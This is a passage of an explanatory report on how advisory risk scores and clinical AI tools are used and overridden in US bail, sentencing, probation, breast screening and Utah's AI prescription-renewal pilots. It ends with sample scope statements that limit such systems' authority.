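The PSA's scoring rules are the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own matrix, like New Jersey's, for turning the scores into a suggested condition of release. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the matrix accounts for local circumstances and values. The judge receives a printout or computer file with the scores, the nine facts, the past events behind them and the recommendation.

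To write a matrix, officials have to decide how much risk justifies supervision or jail, and whether a missed court date is as serious as a new arrest. They can't get either answer from data on past defendants. Suppose that in each of two counties, a quarter of the people who score 4 for risk of missing court miss a court date. One county's matrix could recommend a text-message reminder for them and the other's could recommend cash bail, although the forecast is the same.

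A cutoff may reflect how many prison beds a state wants to free. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report that Virginia wanted to keep 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison to make room for violent ones, so its sentencing commission set the "low risk" cutoff on its sentencing tool to include the lowest-scoring quarter. In July 2004, the cutoff rose by three points, so some people who would have scored too high for diversion in June counted as low-risk in July with the same record.

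The matrix also assumes that the recommended condition does some good. A risk score estimates what will happen if the judge does not intervene, and Imai and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish what an intervention would change. Suppose 100 people share a high score, and 35 of them would be rearrested if released without bail. Cash bail would prevent 12 of those rearrests. It would also lead to the rearrest of 5 people who would not otherwise have been rearrested, perhaps because they lost their jobs during a few weeks in jail. Requiring bail from everyone would therefore reduce rearrests from 35 to 28, and 60 people who would not be rearrested either way would have to pay or stay in jail. The score estimates how many people would be rearrested without bail, but whether bail is worthwhile depends on the reduction of 7, which the score does not estimate.

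### Kentucky's mandatory assessment

According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. In June 2011, a new law made the assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision and introduced a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Judges could still require money if they gave a reason.

In "Assessing Risk Assessment in Action" (2018), Megan Stevenson examined more than a million Kentucky cases and found that judges substantially changed the kind of bail they set, but only slightly more defendants were released before trial. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. The changes in bail then faded as judges returned to their old habits.

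Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimate that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the risk assessment's recommendation. The actual increase was 4 points. Bail terms may have changed more than release rates partly because some judges stopped requiring money bail from people who could have paid it and been released anyway. The 2011 law also changed other parts of the criminal justice system, so the assessment may not account for all of the 4-point increase.

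The economist Alex Albright used the same law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score. Kentucky was already scoring defendants before 2011, so the recommendations added no new forecast. Lenient bail decisions still became about 40% more common in borderline cases when judges received a lenient recommendation. Albright attributes this to a change in the consequences of mistakes for the judge. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody finds out that a person in jail would have been harmless. A judge who followed a lenient recommendation can put some of the blame on it.

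If Albright is right, some of a recommendation's influence does not depend on its accuracy, because a mediocre tool protects judges from blame nearly as well as a good one. A system could then gain authority without being competent, and better testing would not prevent this.

In a 2019 paper, Albright found that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk, even among moderate-risk defendants who came before the same judge. Albright also found that judges in whiter counties followed the new policy more. The first finding shows that a recommendation can widen a racial gap when judges reject it more often for one group, even if it treats equal scores equally. It doesn't prove that any particular judge was biased, because defendants with the same score can differ in other ways that matter to a judge.

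### Virginia's sentencing tool

Virginia judges sentence people under voluntary guidelines and must write a justification if they go outside the recommended range. In July 2002, the state introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud felonies who had no violent convictions and faced jail or prison under the guidelines. If someone scored below the cutoff, the front page of the worksheets had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The judge could then choose probation or, in the more serious cases, a shorter jail term, without justifying it.

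Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the tick mattered by comparing people who scored just below the cutoff with people who scored just above it. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so any difference in their sentences is probably due to the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges diverted only 44% of the people recommended for diversion, and they also diverted 16% of those who were not.

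The state intended the tool only to reduce sentences, but it had no net effect on how many nonviolent offenders went to jail or prison. Sentences fell for people with low scores and rose for people with high ones. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges responded to the absence of a tick as well as to its presence.

There is no robust evidence that moving prison time towards riskier people reduced crime, although it should have. The main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years. Judges also appeared to use the tool less over time.

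Age explains part of the disappointing result. Being under 30 added 13 points to a person's score, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison as an adult added only 9. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. They were also more lenient towards women and unemployed people. The tool still made sentencing harsher for young defendants, whose chance of being locked up rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. It rose by 15 percentage points in a simulation where judges always followed the tool, so judges' discretion prevented almost three-quarters of the increase.

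Among people the tool did not recommend for diversion, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert black defendants than white defendants with similar scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial disparities statewide, although they could not rule out a moderate increase. In the courts that responded most to the tool, sentences for black defendants became about 17% longer relative to those for white defendants.

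A separate tool for sex offenders allowed judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores, but it never recommended shorter ones. Yet after its introduction, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 24% shorter. The tool only ranked offenders, so it could not have shown judges that these offenders were less dangerous overall than they had thought. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they worried about the consequences of releasing someone who then reoffended. They could point to a low score as a second opinion, much as judges in Kentucky could point to the recommendation.

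Judges also differed widely in whether they used the nonviolent tool. In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, half said they always or almost always considered the score, while 38% relied mainly on their own experience. One judge said, "I also don't go to psychics". *Judging Risk*, by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, also describes judges' use of the tool as highly variable. Esthappan's interviews with pretrial judges in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) suggest that judges who use scores do so selectively, sometimes to justify a decision they already favour.

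These decisions were not all the judge's alone. Most convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and the prosecutor, who can see the score during negotiations, often agrees on a sentence with the defence before the judge approves it, so some of the leniency towards young people may have come from the prosecutor.

### Trials in Wisconsin and Utah

A randomised trial gives better evidence than a comparison of years before and after a reform, because the two groups of cases differ only by chance. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and Greiner, 2023) reports on one in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff numbered cases as they came in, and the number determined whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job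 and family. The judge chose mainly between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

In the preliminary data, seeing the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. It may have led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for high-risk men, but Imai and colleagues treat these findings as only suggestive.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) used the same trial and found that the PSA did not help the judge reserve cash bail for people who would otherwise have got into trouble. Following the PSA alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made, and would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often on non-white defendants than on white ones. The results for the PSA alone are less direct than the others because no defendants were randomly assigned to that condition.

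*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the main analysis is limited to a single judge. It also warns that a judge's response to a tool in one case can depend on what she has seen in others. A judge who sees the PSA in every second case may learn what it tends to emphasise and apply that in the cases without it, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it is.

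The newer trial, in four Utah counties, is larger and had a clearer effect. Imai, Shin and colleagues analyse 9,855 first arrests. The judges made the initial decision online from a file, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. In the table below, "released" means only that the judge did not require cash bail. Some of these people stayed in jail for other reasons. The last row is the remainder after subtracting the figures that Imai and colleagues give.

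| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Release recommended, judge released | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Release recommended, judge required cash | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Release not recommended, judge released | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Release not recommended, judge required cash | 29.0% | 30.3% |

Among the people whom the matrix would release, judges released about 20% without seeing the PSA and 28% after seeing it. Seeing the PSA clearly raised the release rate, but judges who saw it still rejected the recommendation in nearly three-quarters of these cases. The effect may have been larger than in Dane County because the Utah judges had so little other information. This is only a guess, since the counties also had different judges and matrices.

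Judges in Utah and Dane County differed from the tool's recommendations in opposite directions. Utah judges were much harsher than the matrix recommended. In Dane County, when the judge did not see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), 20.7% of all cases ended in a signature bond where the PSA would have recommended cash bail. Requiring judges to follow the tool would have kept more Utah defendants out of the cash bail system and put more Dane County defendants into it.

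In Utah, among people whom the matrix would have released and whose judge had not seen the PSA, 14.0% of those who had to post cash bail were rearrested within two years, compared with 9.8% of those released without cash bail. This difference does not show that the judges had spotted risks that the tool missed. Cash bail may itself have raised or lowered people's chance of rearrest, and nobody knows how the same people would have behaved without it.

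### Whether judges who override do better than the algorithm

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who often rejected an algorithm's recommendations. They compared judges to estimate what people in jail would have done if released, then asked whether each judge's overrides produced better results than the algorithm would have.

For 90% of the judges, overriding the algorithm did not improve on its recommendations. Most of these judges chose which defendants to override on no better than random, on average. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing a group of defendants, 20% of whom would miss court or be rearrested, and a judge jails 20 of them instead. If she chose the 20 at random, about 4 would have missed court or been rearrested. If she had noticed something useful about them, the number might be 8 or 10.

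The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events. This fits the argument that a person can improve on a good system mainly by knowing something the system does not.

The study may also help explain the result in Dane County, where the judge outperformed the PSA. If one judge in ten can outperform an algorithm, the judge whom the Dane County trial mostly followed might have been one of them. The two studies also used different tools and methods, so their results may not conflict.

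A court that wanted to restrict overrides to its best judges would first have to identify them, which is difficult because a judge who overrides the tool 50 times a year might look excellent or terrible by chance. The 90% figure undermines one common defence of leaving the final decision to judges, which is that they know better because they see the defendant. Most judges apparently don't learn enough from seeing the defendant to tell which recommendations to reject.

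### Overrides in prisons and probation

Correctional staff have used risk scores longer than most courts have, and many of their tools have an official procedure for overriding the result. An officer adds up the item scores, gets a category such as low or high risk, and may then choose a different category on professional grounds.

Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) studied how staff in Ontario overrode the risk levels assigned by a version of the Level of Service Inventory, a widely used questionnaire about a person's criminal history, work, family and attitudes. Most overrides raised the risk level, and staff used them more for sex offenders than for others. The risk levels predicted reoffending less accurately after the overrides than before, and the loss of accuracy was greater for sex offenders.

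Federal probation officers in the United States use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to decide how closely to supervise people on probation or after prison. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016) found that officers overrode the assessment's risk category for roughly one person in ten, almost always upwards. Federal policy specifically allows this for some groups, including sex offenders and people with serious mental illness. Rearrest rates for the people whom officers had moved up were closer to those of their original category, so the overrides made the assessment less accurate.

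These overrides nearly all go up, which looks more like caution or fear of blame than correction of the tool's errors. If officers were mainly correcting errors in a reasonably well-calibrated tool, they would also move a fair number of people down, because what they learn through supervision should show that some people are less dangerous than their scores suggest. One example is a man who has stopped drinking and moved back in with his family. An officer will have to explain herself if a client she rated low-risk commits a serious crime, but nobody asks her to explain an unnecessary weekly meeting.

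The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence against the officers than it seems, because moving someone to a higher level changes how closely officers watch him. Closer supervision could prevent offences, which would make a justified override look like a mistake. It also catches more violations, which would make the override look better than it was. Without a trial, it is hard to know which effect is larger.

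Officers may also have been considering how serious the next offence would be, as well as how likely. A tool that predicts rearrest for any offence puts a man with a 30% chance of shoplifting in a higher category than a man with a 5% chance of committing a violent sexual assault, but most people would rather the officer watched the second man. The officer would have good reason to override the tool, even though doing so would make the predictions of rearrest less accurate.

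### Overrides with another aim

Judges, too, can have good reasons to depart from a risk score. A sentence is partly a punishment, and many people think a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 35-year-old who committed the same crime, even if the 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend. A judge who diverts the 19-year-old has not necessarily misjudged the risk. Stevenson and Doleac think judges in Virginia were acting on such reasons, and that earlier research has probably exaggerated how often judges mispredict risk. In the published version of their article (2024), they describe the departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives".

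Researchers tested whether judges departed from the official risk score because they had a better sense of the danger. They built a second score from a larger set of facts about each case, which the departures should have matched if the judges were predicting better. They found no such relationship, although departures did follow age, sex and employment. However, the second score also came from court records, so a judge might have been predicting well from evidence that neither score included, such as a defendant's manner in court or a letter from his employer.

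A better test would record the judge's forecast separately from her decision. Before ruling, she would write down her estimate of the chance that the defendant will reoffend, and after ruling, her main reason. Suppose she and the tool both put the chance at 40%, and she diverts him because he is 19. The disagreement is then about punishment, and his later behaviour can't show that she was wrong. If she instead puts the chance at 15%, she disagrees with the tool's forecast, and the outcomes of a few hundred such cases would show how accurate her forecasts are. Researchers could also give judges written cases that have the same risk score and differ only in the defendant's age, to measure how much leniency judges give for youth apart from risk.

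Pursuing another aim justifies overriding a risk score only if that aim is legitimate. The bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues were allowed to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. They may have acted out of mercy or a wish to punish, but neither would have been a lawful reason to override the algorithm. In sentencing, by contrast, youth is a traditional ground for leniency. Race is not a legitimate ground for bail or sentencing decisions, so the pattern Albright found in Kentucky cannot be defended this way.

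### What the advisory label achieved

Judges in Kentucky and Virginia clearly did not let risk scores decide cases for them, which was the outcome feared in *Loomis*. The larger problem for reformers was that judges' interest in the tools faded. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that risk assessment is unlikely to deliver a reform unless departing from it carries a meaningful penalty.

Simulations for Virginia suggest that if judges had strictly followed the tool's recommendations, incarceration would have fallen overall, but young people would have received longer sentences. Judges' freedom to depart from the recommendations therefore limited the tool's effect on young defendants. In Kentucky, the same freedom meant that black defendants benefited less from lenient recommendations.

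Virginia judges did not follow most recommendations to divert defendants, but near the cutoff, one point on the score could still make the difference between probation and jail. An advisory score can have a weak effect across a state and still determine an individual defendant's sentence.

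## Choosing a formal role and writing down its limits

The word "advisory" can describe an alert that a nurse closes in one click or a recommendation that a judge can reject only by giving written reasons. An institution that wants to control a system's influence therefore has to specify what the system does, when it does it, and what happens if nobody intervenes.

### Six roles, from least to most authority

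In the weakest role, the tool only supplies background information, such as a summary of pneumonia guidelines or of a witness's testimony. Before using a tool this way, the institution should test whether its summaries are accurate and complete, and users need the sources so they can check the summaries themselves. The usual error is omission. A physician may spot a wrong dose in a summary but is unlikely to notice a missing warning.

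A second reader checks work that a person has already done, as AI Consult did in the Kenyan clinics. Tests of a system for this role have to show that it catches the first reader's mistakes, because even an accurate system adds almost nothing if it misses the same cases. Having a second reader also tempts the first one to be less careful.

In triage, the system determines which cases get attention first or how much attention each one gets. Evidence for the system has to cover the cases it ranks low, since people will look at those late or only briefly. A sepsis alert works as triage when it sends a nurse to one bed before another, and its worst error is ranking a septic patient at the bottom of the list.

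A default recommendation names an action that goes ahead unless someone chooses another. New Jersey's release framework comes close to this, because a judge who departs from its recommendation has to explain why. Besides an accurate forecast, the court needs evidence that the recommended action works and that judges decide better after seeing the recommendation. People may accept a default without checking it, or because it protects them from blame.

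In action with escalation, the system settles routine cases and hands the rest to a person. It has to decide the routine cases correctly and recognise the ones it should hand over. The dangerous error is classifying a difficult case as routine, because no one else will see it in time. Utah is testing prescription renewals with this role in mind.

When a system acts alone, nobody reviews the individual case. Some clinics use software this way to read retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. This role needs a trial in the clinics that will use the software, with the staff who will take the photographs, and a comparison with the care patients would otherwise get. If the software misreads a certain kind of photograph, it will repeat the mistake in every clinic that uses it, whereas a physician's mistake affects her own patients.

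One system can have several roles. If a sepsis alert sent a nurse to the bedside and also opened an antibiotic order with the boxes already ticked, it would combine triage with a default recommendation, and the hospital would need evidence for each role.

### The billing classes

The American Medical Association (AMA) has its own scale, in an appendix to the codes that American hospitals and physicians use for billing. As National Law Review explains, the appendix has three classes:

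- **Assistive** software supplies relevant data, such as a "risk for" a condition, and a clinician must interpret and report the result. One example estimates the risk of heart dysfunction from an electrocardiogram.
- **Augmentative** software produces a new measurement that points to a particular condition, such as an estimate of blood flow through a narrowed coronary artery. Whether a clinician has to interpret it depends on the service.
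- **Autonomous** software reaches a conclusion, in the form of a diagnosis or an intervention, without a clinician's interpretation. The example is retinal imaging.

These classes describe how much clinical work the software does, not how much its result determines a patient's care. If hospital policy requires a blood test whenever an assistive score passes 6, that score has more authority in practice than an autonomous diagnosis that a physician always reviews. National Law Review also warns that labeling software "autonomous" doesn't remove any legal duty of human oversight.

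The AMA has proposed a way to bill for analyses that algorithms produce without a physician at the point of care, which would mainly benefit software labeled autonomous. This could give a hospital a financial reason to prefer autonomous software, so the hospital should choose the software's role before it considers billing.

### Triage in Swedish breast screening

The best evidence for a triage role comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images.

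In 2025, Hernström and colleagues reported in The Lancet Digital Health how many cancers were found at screening. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026, adding interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening.

| | AI triage | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
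| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI triage, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The researchers designed the trial to test whether triage would lead to more interval cancers, and triage passed that test. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't establish that triage prevents these cancers. It also didn't measure deaths, and some of the extra tumours found at screening may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm.

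A radiologist looked at every mammogram in both groups. The trial therefore supports dropping the second reader for most women, but not letting software clear a mammogram alone. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from triage and how much from the marks on the images. In Dratsch's experiment, radiologists often followed wrong suggestions, and some in Sweden may have done so too, but the new workflow still did better than the old one. A hospital should prefer a trial of the whole workflow to a test of the software by itself.

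### Authority that depends on evidence

On 13 October 2026, the AMA released a framework for "agentic" AI that performs clinical functions. Its central principle, as Kallur quotes it, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Providers using the framework consider four topics: what the AI does; the evidence that it can do it and the risk if it fails; its authority and the oversight it needs; and who is accountable.

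A sepsis alert might prompt a nurse to examine adult inpatients on general wards, with no authority to do anything more. If the alert misses a case, the patient still gets ordinary care, so the alert needs less evidence than software that orders antibiotics. The AMA would divide accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The hospital would therefore be accountable for a badly chosen threshold, and the nurse for a careless examination. The hospital should regularly reconsider how much evidence the alert needs and how much authority it should have, since either answer can change. The framework is not binding, and each hospital still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

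A regulator could decide that instead. Abu Dhabi's Department of Health published its AI Clinician Framework the same month. According to WAM's *The Department of Health* (2026), the framework sets out how AI might eventually get permission to perform activities that now require a licensed clinician. The department would assess a system's competence at each activity, and a wider scope would require stronger evidence. A human physician's licence, by contrast, covers a broad field from the start, and the employer narrows it.

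Abu Dhabi's framework also keeps physician oversight and accountability at every level of scope, whereas the AMA's principle allows oversight to change with the evidence. But the framework does not yet authorise any system to treat patients. Later policies will define the activities, evidence and thresholds. The Arabic announcement, WAM's *دائرة الصحة*, describes a research programme in a "living lab".

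The American agency that runs Medicare uses similar language but may accept a lower standard. National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* reports that the agency's non-binding roadmap of 13 November 2026 proposes a "competency-based approach" to authorising devices and a "better than today" standard. Comparing AI with the care people actually get is fair, particularly where they get none, but the result then depends on the comparison group. For example, the roadmap cites Microsoft's study of difficult cases, which compared AI with physicians who were not allowed to look anything up.

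### The case against letting authority grow

A system's good record under supervision may not predict how it will perform without supervision, because the supervision helped produce that record. A physician who approves every decision stops bad ones before they cause harm, and staff who know the system is on trial watch it closely.

Authority is also easier to extend than to take back. Suppose a hospital lets software clear half of its mammograms without a radiologist's review, hires fewer radiologists over the next five years, and then discovers a fault. It can switch the software off in a minute, but it can't hire enough radiologists that quickly. Those it still has may be out of practice, if the Polish colonoscopy study's finding about lost skill is correct.

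Another argument is that some duties don't depend on accuracy. The American Medical Association's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) holds that physicians will remain responsible for weighing risks against a patient's preferences and goals, however capable the technology becomes. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* goes further, describing the Texas group's opposition to AI as an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool. Physicians' associations have an obvious interest in keeping this work for physicians, but the point about preferences is sound. It is a reason to limit which tasks a system can take over, though it doesn't show that a physician has to approve every routine renewal.

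A fixed limit on AI's role also has drawbacks. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), an executive at Intermountain Health expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035. A rule that only a physician may renew prescriptions doesn't help someone who runs out of blood-pressure tablets and can't get an appointment. If Sweden had not allowed software any role in triage, the radiologists would probably have found fewer cancers.

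The objections are strongest when a system's authority spreads from one task to another or when nobody can withdraw it. An institution can partly answer them by giving the system authority only for the task it was tested on, deciding in advance what would end that authority, and keeping enough trained staff to take over. In court, this approach works for forecasts but not for the decision to detain, because no track record can show that a system has been right about what is just.

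### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is trying to extend AI's authority in stages. In January 2026, it agreed to let a company called Doctronic test AI that renews prescriptions. State law normally reserves renewals for licensed professionals, but the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created by a 2024 act, can waive specific rules for a limited test. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a 12-month term, requires monthly reports, lets the office end the test at any time for any reason, and leaves patients free to sue.

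Utah cannot waive federal law. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends partly on the FDA keeping to that position.

A patient proves who they are and picks the drug they want to renew. The AI checks the earlier prescription and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in health. It can renew for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a dose. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the AI could renew 190 common medicines at launch, but no painkillers, ADHD drugs or injections. The AI also can't renew controlled substances.

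Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases:

1. A physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. The AI sends the renewal, and a physician reviews it soon afterwards.
3. The AI sends the renewal, and physicians review a random sample.

In every phase, the AI must escalate cases that are complex, contain conflicting information or fall outside the guidelines, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician. The AI's role in phase 1 is effectively default recommendation, and it acts with escalation only from phase 2 onwards.

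Doctronic told the state that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The company reviewed those cases itself, and choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another 90 days.

### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it immediately. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new interactions, adjust the dose, and make sure the drug still works. Without these checks, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for years.

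The state refused the next day. It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. This was a good answer about phase 1 but a weaker one about the later phases, which were the ones the board feared.

Some of the checks also need information that the AI may not have. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that Doctronic's system can't measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, while a pharmacist can. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, and compared that requirement with the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is relevant because a busy physician may also renew lisinopril without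 a recent reading.

### The five-month results

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's figures for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. For 1,000 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

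| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) | 720 |
| AI escalated | 193 | 87 (thought it overcautious) | 280 |

The 87 unnecessary escalations take up time but are otherwise fairly harmless. The 65 cases matter more because in phase 3 most of those renewals would go out without a physician seeing them. Many would probably do no harm. In an update about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the disagreements reported so far between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk" and said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It also had no robust evidence of benefit yet, and an outside team had found weaknesses that a user could exploit deliberately.

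The physicians' agreement with the AI is weaker evidence than it seems, because they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered and couldn't catch a problem it had failed to ask about. They also saw the AI's recommendation, which may have made them more likely to agree. The state could test this by having physicians decide a few hundred cases without seeing the recommendation.

### What 250 clean prescriptions can prove

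According to Becker's Hospital Review, physicians were to check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, after which the AI would handle that class autonomously. The state's letter instead adds a phase of after-the-fact review between these two stages. Either arrangement raises the question of what 250 prescriptions can establish.

Suppose physicians find no errors in them. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^250. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

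(1 − *p*)^250 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012.

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1.2%, or 120 errors in 10,000 renewals. (When there are no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives this limit approximately.) A single error among the 250 would raise the limit to about 1.9%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 renewals without an error.

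Whether 1.2% is acceptable depends on the error. It might be acceptable for a renewal that should have waited for a routine blood test, but not for one that puts a patient in hospital. The calculation assumes that physicians notice every error and that later patients resemble the first 250. If one patient in 500 has a kidney problem that makes a drug dangerous, there is about a 60% chance that the first 250 include no such patient, in which case the review would not test how the AI handles them.

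### Scope creep and the pilot's status

In a JAMA Health Forum commentary, Michelle Mello of Stanford University warned of "scope creep". According to TechTarget's summary, once an institution has accepted a tool, the vendor may be able to change it considerably without the scrutiny it first faced. The contract gives this worry some support, because the office's director can amend the safety protocol in writing after consulting the licensing division. Written approval is a safeguard, but the contract doesn't require new tests before each change. Mello also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if prescribing errors injure patients.

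So far, Doctronic's scope has shrunk slightly. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Utah kept the programme but dropped two drugs from the list. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that a physician still had to approve every renewal in October. The 12-month term ends in January 2027.

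The state's programme has grown much faster. On 5 October, it announced three more pilots. In one, an app from Nolla Health writes first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Physicians check prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, then check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that Nolla can move to the next phase only if physicians agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions (Doctronic's 91% would fall short) and the AI misses no "hard stops", meaning patients who must not have the drug.

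Nolla's agreement is clearer than Doctronic's about what the system must achieve to get more authority, and the licensing board chose the physician who oversees the reviews. But finding no errors in 100 patients only rules out error rates above about 3%. In the last phase, if five patients receive a prescription they should not have, a 10% sample has only a 41% chance of including any of them. That risk may be tolerable for acne cream, whose usual side effects are redness and peeling, but the same plan would be reckless for a blood thinner.

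### When practice changes the role

A system can gain authority without anyone agreeing to give it. In June 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported on Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong because he had leukaemia, which can disturb the white-cell count much as an infection does. Hospital rules required her to draw blood unless a physician approved an exception, and she said she would face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew the blood, and the patient did not have sepsis. The hospital said its clinicians, not the algorithm, make the final decision.

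That was true of the physicians, but for Beebe the alert was close to an order. The hospital could defend the rule, since a blood test does little harm and nurses sometimes dismiss correct alerts. It should then state that the alert orders a blood test, test the system for that role, and decide what to do about patients with leukaemia. Calling the alert advisory hid that anyone had made these choices.

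Other nurses report similar rules. National Nurses United, a union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses in 2023, and 24% said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in the patient's interest. Of these, 17% said they could override it, 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31% were not allowed to override it. The union campaigns against this kind of software and the respondents may not be typical, so the figures can't be used to estimate how common such rules are. But permission to override varied among the respondents, so a hospital has to put its rule in writing.

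Shielding physicians from liability would not solve this, because a nurse in Beebe's position is more worried about her manager than about a lawsuit. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA decided in November 2026 to seek laws that would shield physicians from liability when they decline an AI recommendation.

### Two sample scope statements

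A scope statement needs numbers and named people so that staff can tell when the system has exceeded its limits. The samples below are for an invented hospital and an invented county, and each institution should replace the numbers with figures from its own tests.

**Sepsis alert**

| | |
|---|---|
| Task | Identify adults who may have sepsis and prompt a nurse to examine them. |
| Population | Patients aged 18 or over in the emergency department and on general wards, using the software version that the hospital tested here. |
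| Exclusions | Children, intensive care, patients already receiving treatment for sepsis, and patients with leukaemia. Staff check excluded patients by the usual clinical signs. |
| Permitted action | The system alerts the bedside nurse, who examines the patient within 15 minutes. It does not order tests or drugs. If it cannot make a prediction, the screen shows "no prediction". Staff do not treat the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is well. |
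| Who may override, and how | The nurse may close the alert after examining the patient, by choosing or typing a reason. She needs nobody's permission, and managers do not discipline staff for overrides made in good faith. Only a physician or other licensed prescriber decides on antibiotics. |
| Triggers for suspension | The chief medical officer switches the alert off if fewer than 1 in 10 alerts are correct over a month, if it catches fewer than half of sepsis cases in a quarter, or if the vendor changes the software before the hospital has retested it. |
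| Expiry | Permission ends after 12 months unless the hospital repeats the local test and renews it. |

The pretrial statement gives the system a smaller role. It removes the recommendation, so the judge receives a forecast without a policy for acting on it. It also requires her to give reasons for every decision, because requiring them only when she departs from the score would make the score a default again. A New Jersey court could not adopt the whole statement without a change in the law.

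**Pretrial score**

| | |
|---|---|
| Task | Estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court, and how likely to be arrested again, before trial. |
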